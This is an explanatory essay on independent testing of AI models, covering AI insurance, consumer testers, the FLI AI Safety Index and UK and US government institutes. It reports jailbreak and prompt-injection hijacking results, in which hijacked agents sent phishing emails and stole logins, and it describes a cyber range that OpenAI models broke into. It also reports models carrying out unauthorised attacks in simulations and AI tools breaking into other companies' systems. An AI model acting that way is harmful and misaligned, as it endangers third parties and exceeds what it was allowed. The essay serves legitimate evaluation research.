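A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs thousands of simulated attacks on a customer's system, certifies it against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and then adds insurance. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* names the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as AIUC's first public customer. The insurer Beazley carries the policies on its books, so AIUC's stake in avoiding losses depends on its contract with Beazley. Another firm, Testudo, works from records of AI lawsuits, of which there are still few.

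AIUC-1 certifies one customer's system at a time and doesn't rank the underlying models, though insurers could use such a ranking. Trout and colleagues propose setting premiums partly by test scores while claims data are scarce. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The results varied dramatically between models of similar ability, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer covering businesses that use these models would want to know which ones reproduce copyrighted text.

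The same report calls on insurers to form or support an AI research body similar to IIHS. People from QBE, Generali, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the report, but AIUC led the work and, as some in the industry told Rosanes, has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance.

For frequent, moderate losses such as leaked data or bad advice, the proposal seems sound. Insurers could split the cost of testing in proportion to their premiums, as IIHS members do. But Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. The exclusion is prudent because three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. However, it would also remove much of an insurer's reason to care whether OpenAI's model or Anthropic's is safer.

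### Why claims data can't price a catastrophe

Ordinary insurance depends on losses that are largely independent and have a known upper limit, two of the criteria in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Car crashes suit this kind of insurance well. There are millions of them, one driver's crash rarely causes another's, and an insurer can learn within a year or two whether a new car model is expensive to cover.

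An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid would be different. Suppose such a disaster would cost $50 billion. An insurer would need $500 million in annual premiums just to cover the average loss if the chance is 1% a year, but $50 million if the chance is 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second, so a clean record would barely help the insurer choose between them. Even with a yearly risk of 26%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of ten years without a disaster.

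An AI insurer will not have ten comparable years of claims either. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which makes old claims a poor guide to current models. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Trout, who works at AIUC, would not let a lab meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because the lab would only be insuring itself. Under joint ownership, each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, much as American reactor owners do, and so would have a financial stake in knowing which models were dangerous.

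Critics of relying on insurers for safety point out that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, or accept superficial compliance. A single insurer would face less pressure to cut prices, but it would have only a handful of members to share a huge loss. Trout and colleagues expect governments to bear most of the cost of the largest disasters, which would give governments their own financial reason to pay for the tests.

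## Consumer organisations that buy and test products

Consumer organisations test products on behalf of the people who buy them, who also provide most of the funding. Two of the best known are Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that began in 1936 as Consumers Union, and Stiftung Warentest, which the German parliament set up in 1964.

### How the two organisations work

Consumer Reports buys products anonymously from ordinary shops, including about 50 cars a year from dealers. It tests most of them in its own laboratories and on its own track in Connecticut. It takes no advertising and doesn't rate free samples. Most of its income comes from subscriptions, donations and grants, but it also earns commission when readers buy through some links on its website.

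Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously and carries no advertising. It designs each test but hires independent laboratories to run it. According to a Monocle article that gave figures for 2015, it used about 200 laboratories and each test cost up to €50,000. For services such as insurance advice, trained testers pose as customers.

Stiftung Warentest gives German manufacturers a formal say in its methods. For each comparative test, the foundation consults a panel of outside experts about which products to include and how to test them. Manufacturers' representatives usually outnumber the panel's other members, according to *Hinweise zum Vorschlags- und Auswahlverfahren industrieller Experten für Fachbeiräte der Stiftung Warentest*, a guide from the Federation of German Industries (BDI). The panel only advises, but according to BDI the foundation must give written reasons if it overrides the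 majority on a serious point. The foundation then sends manufacturers the final protocol and later shows them the measurements before grading the products, according to its *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023). A company can therefore point out a faulty reading but has no chance to bargain over its grade. Consumer Reports has no equivalent of these panels.

Giving companies notice lets them prepare. The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'* (2012) reports that Stiftung Warentest noticed that some products, including orange juice, had changed after its tests. It began telling its advisers only that it planned to test juices, without saying which kind. It also retests some products whose makers advertise their grades. In 2023 it checked 72 and found no changes worth objecting to, but in 2022 one company lost the right to use its logo.

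That logo creates a conflict of interest, because a tester that gave more good grades could sell more licences to use it. Companies pay between €11,300 and €65,200 to use the logo in advertisements, and in 2023 these licences brought in €5.7 million, or 8.9% of the foundation's income. The conflict is milder than under issuer-pays, because the foundation chooses the products and grades them before anyone buys a licence.

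The German state founded Stiftung Warentest but doesn't run it. A seven-member supervisory board appoints the chief executive. An advisory council, with six seats each for consumers, industry and independent experts, can suggest tests and veto planned ones. A veto can keep a product category out of the magazine but can't change a test result.

The government has also given up its financial leverage over the foundation. For years it paid an annual grant, partly to make up for the advertising the foundation refused. The grant was €5 million in 2015 and €490,000 in 2023, its last year, by which time the foundation had built up an endowment of €180 million. Investment income in 2023 was €6.9 million, nearly as much as the €7.3 million the foundation spent on outside testing and other direct test costs. An endowment would be a good way to fund an AI tester that has to criticise companies the government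 likes, because the government can't threaten to withhold money it has already handed over.

### Lawsuits over bad ratings

Companies have often sued over bad ratings, and the resulting case law protects testers well, though not completely.

The leading American case is *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through the Bose 901 loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room", though the listeners had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. Bose sued for product disparagement, and the trial judge found the statement false and awarded about $115,000. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three.

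The justices assumed, without deciding, that Bose had to prove "actual malice", which in American libel law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. They ruled that appeal judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves, and found that a badly chosen word didn't amount to it. Under this standard, testers can therefore make honest mistakes in describing what they observed without being liable for libel.

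The Suzuki case shows that using that protection can be expensive. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden swerves. Suzuki sued in 1996, saying the testers had driven the Samurai through the original course 37 times without a problem and then changed the course until the car tipped. Consumers Union replied that the car had also tipped on the original course when a different staff member was driving, and that the new course reproduced what had happened.

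A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2002 that a jury could reasonably find actual malice. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. Consumers Union stood by its test but conceded that readers might have misunderstood its statement that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", which it had not meant to apply to routine driving. By then the lawsuit had lasted eight years, and Suzuki had stopped selling the car in the United States.

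AI testers do something similar when they keep changing their prompts until a model misbehaves. This is a legitimate way to find faults, but a comparison is fair only if the tester puts the same extra effort into every model. Saving the failed attempts would help the tester prove this.

Under German law, whether a product test is lawful depends first on its quality. A leading maker of ski bindings sued over a 1969 report by Stiftung Warentest, complaining of unscientific criteria, an unrepresentative selection and departures from the original protocol. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the suit in 1975. According to BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, the court required a test to be neutral, objective and expert. Objective means that the tester honestly tries to be right, even if it fails, and expert means that its methods and conclusions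 are defensible. A tester that meets these conditions has wide freedom to choose its own criteria, but deliberate distortion or a deliberately one-sided selection is unlawful.

Later rulings widened that freedom. In 1987 the same court ruled that the foundation could fail a garden shredder on safety by applying stricter requirements than Germany's industrial standards. A Berlin court ruled in 1998 that testers could also set stricter requirements than the law if they made clear why. The federation advised its members in 2011 that suing was seldom worthwhile, since no court had ever ordered the foundation to pay damages in a final judgment. It also thought the foundation would very rarely, if ever, be caught making a false statement of fact, because courts treat test results as opinions.

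Two years later, Stiftung Warentest failed a Ritter Sport nut chocolate for misleading labelling. The label promised natural flavouring, but the laboratory had found piperonal, a vanilla-like substance. The foundation concluded that the piperonal was synthetic because it knew of no natural way to make it on an industrial scale. Ritter Sport's supplier said it had such a method. A Munich court barred the foundation from repeating the claim and confirmed the ban in January 2014, and the foundation lost its appeal that September. It had measured the piperonal correctly but couldn't prove it was synthetic. An AI tester would make the same mistake if it found that a model refused fewer requests than before and reported that the developer had deliberately weakened the safeguards.

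In a more recent case, Stiftung Warentest rated a Pyrexx smoke detector "poor" in its January 2021 issue. It withdrew the grade in February 2024, after a court-appointed expert and specialists it had itself consulted concluded that the test conditions had put the detector at a disadvantage. In 2026 a Frankfurt appeals court held Stiftung Warentest liable in principle for the consequences. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) calls the ruling a turning point, but the court did not question the right to rate products. MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court* explains that the dispute was about whether the procedure was reliable.

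A foundation with a €180 million endowment can survive such a ruling, but a small AI testing group might not. An AI tester in Germany would be wise to let the labs check its setup in advance, since a misconfigured harness could similarly disadvantage a model.

### The car seat ratings of 2007

Consumer Reports had already made a similar mistake with infant car seats. In January 2007 it reported that only two of the 12 seats it tested performed well in frontal crashes at 35 mph and side crashes at 38 mph, and that some flew off their bases. It withdrew the report two weeks later.

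The error was in the side test. Consumer Reports wanted to reproduce a crash in which one car drives into the side of another at 38 mph. If the cars weigh the same and the second is standing still, conservation of momentum means the second car's speed changes by only about 19 mph. But the outside laboratory mounted the seats on a sled and changed their speed by about 38 mph, which is what would happen to the standing car if it were hit at about 76 mph.

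NHTSA, the road safety regulator, found the problem when it examined the data. It calculated that the test simulated an impact at more than 70 mph. The agency then tested the same seats under the intended conditions, and they stayed on their bases.

Consumer Reports asked two outside specialists to find out what had gone wrong, and published an account that March. The organisation had not communicated clearly with the laboratory about what the test should simulate. It promised to involve more outside experts in designing complicated tests, supervise hired laboratories more closely and scrutinise results that differed sharply from other people's. The original report was partly right. In 2008 Evenflo recalled about a million of its Discovery seats, one of the models tested, because they could come off their bases in some severe side impacts.

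The tester's independence did not prevent this error. Someone else needed the data, expertise and a laboratory to find it. Manufacturers might have found it before publication if the tester had let them comment on the protocol.

### What ordinary access to a model can reveal

Consumer organisations already test chatbots as ordinary users. Which?, a British counterpart of Consumer Reports, put 40 questions to six AI tools in 2025. Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, and Meta AI lowest, at 55%. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. ChatGPT didn't point out that the allowance was only £20,000. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which a company called Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok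 more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

A tester with a paid account can measure how often a model complies with dangerous requests, whether it flatters a deluded user, and whether its behaviour has changed a month after release. The tester gets the same product as customers, including its filters. If the tester hides its identity, the developer can't give it a specially prepared version, though the model may still recognise the questions as a test.

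Comparing how often models fail takes many requests when failures are rare. Suppose one model complies with 2% of forbidden requests and another with 4%. With 500 independent requests to each, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the tester couldn't be confident that the models differ. With 2,000 requests each, the margin falls to about 1.1 points. But sending thousands of requests for help with crimes makes the tester look like a criminal, and the developer may close the account.

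A tester can't buy everything it needs. Measuring dangerous capabilities usually requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which the developer has to supply. Only the developer can provide models before release, records of how its staff use them, or the full reasoning behind an answer when the product shows only a summary. The developer may also have to confirm which model produced an answer, because a chatbot can switch models without notifying the user.

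If a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be downloaded, anyone can run it privately, remove its refusals and test it as many times as they like. DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights for many of their models, so an independent tester can examine these more thoroughly than it can examine Claude or ChatGPT.

Consumer organisations could also adapt to how quickly AI models change. Stiftung Warentest tests many electronic products continuously and adds results to an online database soon after each test. It shares the cost of some tests with consumer groups in other countries, which lets them cover nearly the whole market for many products. A similar group could buy access to every major model and rerun its tests whenever a developer announced a change.

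A consumer organisation's subscribers might not want to pay for the tests that matter most to everyone else. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it gives good medical advice or encourages a child to self-harm. The parent has little personal reason to prefer a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because they could become a victim whichever chatbot they buy. Consumer organisations are therefore well suited to testing for harm to users, but would probably need grants or an endowment to test for harm to other people.

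### Terms of service and protection for good-faith testers

A consumer organisation that buys a car can crash it without asking the manufacturer, but one that pays for a chatbot only gets access to the developer's computers, and the developer can end that access at any time.

The developers' terms also restrict what customers may do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic limit building competing products. OpenAI's terms also forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's forbid jailbreaking for harmful output without its permission. Testing how well safeguards resist attack requires trying to bypass them. Companies have enforced such rules against critics. Around the end of 2023, Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator would reproduce recognisable frames from films.

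American law protects a tester's right to publish results better than its right to run the tests. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from enforcing a licence term that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from posting honest reviews. It is not clear that either would help a tester whose account a lab had closed for jailbreaking. The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so criminal prosecution merely for breaking a website's terms looks unlikely, but a company could still sue for breach of contract.

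*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour). Companies would also not suspend these researchers' accounts for such testing (a technical safe harbour). Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

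The technical half is harder to arrange, because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. Under the proposal, a trusted outside body, such as a university, would vet researchers in advance, or suspended users would get a fair appeal. Advance vetting would end testers' anonymity if the company could see which accounts were theirs. The outside body could prevent this by holding the list itself and releasing a tester's name only after a suspension.

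A company can withdraw a voluntary promise after an embarrassing report. Legislation would be more durable, but one attempt to get legal protection has already failed. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety researchers from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' terms and account suspensions, which copyright law didn't control. A law aimed at those terms could require large developers to let good-faith testers buy access and publish their findings, while still allowing action against people who use the results to cause harm. Germany's three conditions would be a reasonable starting point for defining good faith, because they require care and honesty without requiring the tester to be right.

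### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* is the closest thing AI has to a consumer magazine's ratings table. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026, grading nine companies.

FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. It used public documents, news reports and other organisations' test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

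| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
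| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | No |

The experts graded no company higher than a D+ on existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

Unlike a consumer test, FLI's index mostly grades companies' policies and conduct. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores from safety benchmarks run on the models themselves, and they would make up about 7% of the overall score if every indicator counted equally within its area. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. The ranking also changes with the kind of evidence. Meta came fourth overall, but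 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, the area that includes the benchmarks.

A more serious criticism is that companies supply much of the evidence about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, which could mean that safer companies are more open, or that openness earned them better grades. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind objected that its safety work extended well beyond what the index captured. Companies can fill such gaps by answering the survey, but FLI can't verify their answers.

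Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one line of the report lists its grade as a C+. The panel had only seven experts and no fixed weights, so a different panel could easily have given OpenAI a C+.

Other critics doubt that one grade can sum up a company's conduct. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) pointed out that top-ranked Anthropic was facing questions about whether its technology had helped to target an Iranian school where a strike killed around 120 girls. FLI had added an indicator for military use in this edition, and its experts criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", but Anthropic still received the best grade for current harms. A reader who considers military use decisive would have to look beyond the overall grade, just as a driver with brittle ribs had to look beyond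 a car's star rating.

FLI also campaigns on the issues it grades. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered FLI's own survey. With equal weights, moving from the lowest mark to the highest on either indicator would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score, enough to lift OpenAI to C+ or Anthropic to B−. The outside experts who assign the grades are free to ignore either indicator, but FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether they did.

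## Government AI institutes as testers

Consumer organisations can test only the products developers sell. Government institutes sometimes get a model before its release, with its safeguards switched off, and can ask their countries' security agencies what a serious attack looks like. The two best known are UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Neither has a legal right to this access to models, so both depend on developers to cooperate.

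### What the institutes test and publish

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 and runs it from its technology department. AISI reports that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make chemical and biological weapons, how well safeguards hold up, and whether models sabotage the work they are given. In 2025 it had annual funding of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff.

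Labs have often given UK AISI early access to their models. In 2024 it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, together with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. But the testing periods can be short. In November 2026, UK AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

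The institute has become more willing to name models. When it published results for five models in May 2024, it concealed their identities by labelling them with colours such as Red and Purple. It now names the model in most of its reports, but many of these cover only one developer. In September 2026, for example, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but this doesn't help someone choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has also compared models from different developers. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in a study published in March 2026, and a few weeks later found GPT-5.5 about as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

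CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and does not regulate companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The plan also calls for CAISI to evaluate American models for national security risks, but it does not call for publishing the results. A Chinese developer's bad result is therefore much more likely to become public than an American developer's.

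### CAISI and the White House

In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

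The White House also has a large say in who gets new models. By July it was dictating which companies could use the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. CAISI's tests may well inform these decisions, but no public rule sets out which result would delay a release or who could overrule the testers. (Bills in Congress would create such powers.)

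CAISI has been in turmoil. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

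The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has never had much money. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, a small fraction of UK AISI's annual budget.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its best-known comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

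CAISI tested how vulnerable AI agents were to hijacking through prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

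The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result, because NIST's announcement gives both percentages for jailbreaking but only the ratio for hijacking. A 12-to-1 ratio could mean that the American agents followed 1% of the malicious instructions and DeepSeek's followed 12%, or that the rates were 8% and 96%. A company could perhaps accept a 12% rate, but a 96% rate would rule out using DeepSeek for almost anything connected to email.

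Hijacking rates also depend heavily on the attack. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor reported that the strongest existing attack had hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of trials. A new attack, developed with UK AISI's help, succeeded in 81%. American labs may have trained their models to resist well-known attacks, so DeepSeek's disadvantage could be smaller against new ones.

#### Was the comparison fair?

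The announcement gave critics plenty of reason to suspect bias. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, which gives CAISI a stake in American models doing well.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, criticized the report in a 2025 essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He argued that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models and was presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a foreign threat. Hartford has an interest too, since he publishes models with their refusals removed. But he was right to distinguish a model that is easy to jailbreak from one built to spy on its users.

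The cost comparison also looks selective. CAISI states in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but its evidence is that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI had four American models to choose from, and any of the other three might have cost more than DeepSeek's.

The main safety finding is much harder to dismiss, because testers outside the government found the same weakness. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested models on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using an automated jailbreaking method. DeepSeek R1 complied with every request, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with an old version of GPT-4o, and said its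 external filters made it safer.

However, in Cisco's tests an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, complied with 96% of the requests, almost as many as R1. Llama and R1 both have downloadable weights, so CAISI's most useful comparison for jailbreaking would be between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, the only American model in its set that anyone can download. Averaging gpt-oss with closed models makes it harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the developer and how much from the way it releases its models.

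CAISI also found that DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did. This may be a useful warning to an American newspaper. But CAISI chose which government's propaganda to look for, and a test for misleading claims favoured by the American government might rank the models differently.

#### More recent tests of Chinese models

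In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks, according to AISI. The British institute's participation makes the result more credible than another from the American institute alone would be, though Britain is hardly neutral between the United States and China.

UK AISI had also compared open and closed models on its own that month. It found that GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Measuring the gap in months is more informative than stating that American AI "dominates", because a company can use the figure to estimate when anyone with enough computing power will be able to download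 and run models with today's most dangerous abilities.

### What Chinese testers find

Chinese institutions have also tested American models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested models from both countries for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks.

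Zones this broad don't produce much of a ranking. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which opened in November 2025, produces a better one. It covers about 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, and its risk scores combine a model's capabilities with how well it refuses to do harm. A capable model with strong safeguards can therefore score as lower risk than a weaker model with poor safeguards. In its first report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed at low risk over the previous year, while the risk from xAI's Grok had risen quickly.

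So Chinese and American testers broadly agree that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have comparatively good safeguards. This is the most convincing evidence that CAISI's jailbreaking result reflected more than patriotism, since Concordia had no obvious reason to favour American companies. It also counts against Lutnick's framing, as does the overall grade of F that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave to both DeepSeek and xAI, the American company that makes Grok.

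The US and Chinese governments disagree about how a safe model should handle political speech. China requires chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The first risk the standard lists is content that violates core socialist values. Refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would help a model pass China's assessment, but CAISI would count the refusal as censorship.

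The testers also have unequal access to models. CAISI can test DeepSeek's or Moonshot's downloadable models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A Chinese institute that doubts an American score for a new Claude model may have no lawful way to check it.

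### UK AISI's Zero Energy test

Few private groups could build a test like UK AISI's hardest cyber test, a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model tries to break into, and this one imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design. UK AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy.

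The models started on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login details or internet connection. They had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account for the company's research systems. They received no instructions beyond the goal, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The results, published on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), were:

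| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

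The sample is large enough to separate both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show which Astra is more reliable. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20. Only time and cost are left to rank them by. American crash ratings reached a similar point when nearly every car earned top marks. UK AISI had expected the range to remain useful for much longer.

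#### The setup error

UK AISI had misconfigured the range's router. The error let a model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The mistake weakens the claim that these models can break into a well-defended company from outside. It affects the ranking less, because every model was tested on the same faulty range. But it may have helped the stronger models more, since a model had to find the fault and work out how to exploit it. UK AISI disclosed the error in its report and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

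The range was also easier than a real company in some ways. It had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder. The testers had switched off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. But the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says UK AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time or better tools might have helped the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

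#### Only one developer's models

All three models came from OpenAI, so the report can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's best models. UK AISI expects to test other labs' models later.

Voluntary testing can penalize labs that cooperate. OpenAI handed over a model before release with its safeguards off, and newspapers then reported that its models had beaten Britain's hardest hacking test. A lab that refused would have avoided such headlines. The results did help OpenAI by supporting its decision to give the model its highest cyber risk rating, and the company told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards after the test. A tester could remove the penalty for cooperating by withholding each result from the public until it had tested several labs' models, as long as it warned governments and the developer immediately.

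### The argument for public testers

The fullest argument for government testing is in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues. They studied nine auditing systems in other industries and asked when a public body should do the auditing itself.

Whether a government institute should do the testing depends on how much harm a failure could do, how sensitive the information is, and how expensive it is to check a company's claims. A customer can hire an auditor if a failure would hurt only that customer, but if it could hurt thousands of strangers, nobody in the transaction has enough reason to pay for a thorough audit. Sensitive information strengthens the case for government testing, because a government can give its testers security clearance and punish leaks. When claims are expensive to check, a private auditor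 can save money by checking less, and its client may not mind.

Frontier AI scores high on all of these. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the safety tests that need the most access. A white-box test lets the tester examine a model's weights and internal workings, and a grey-box test gives partial access to them. Under public oversight, private auditors could run black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and check a company's management and security.

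Zero Energy supports their view of sensitive information, since it used a national security agency's expertise and needed a version of the model that OpenAI wouldn't release to the public. However, the regimes they draw on for staffing levels include nuclear safety and medicines, where regulators can inspect a company without its consent. UK AISI and CAISI have little power to do this.

#### Voluntary access

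The weakness of UK AISI's position became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan reports that a senior official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model.

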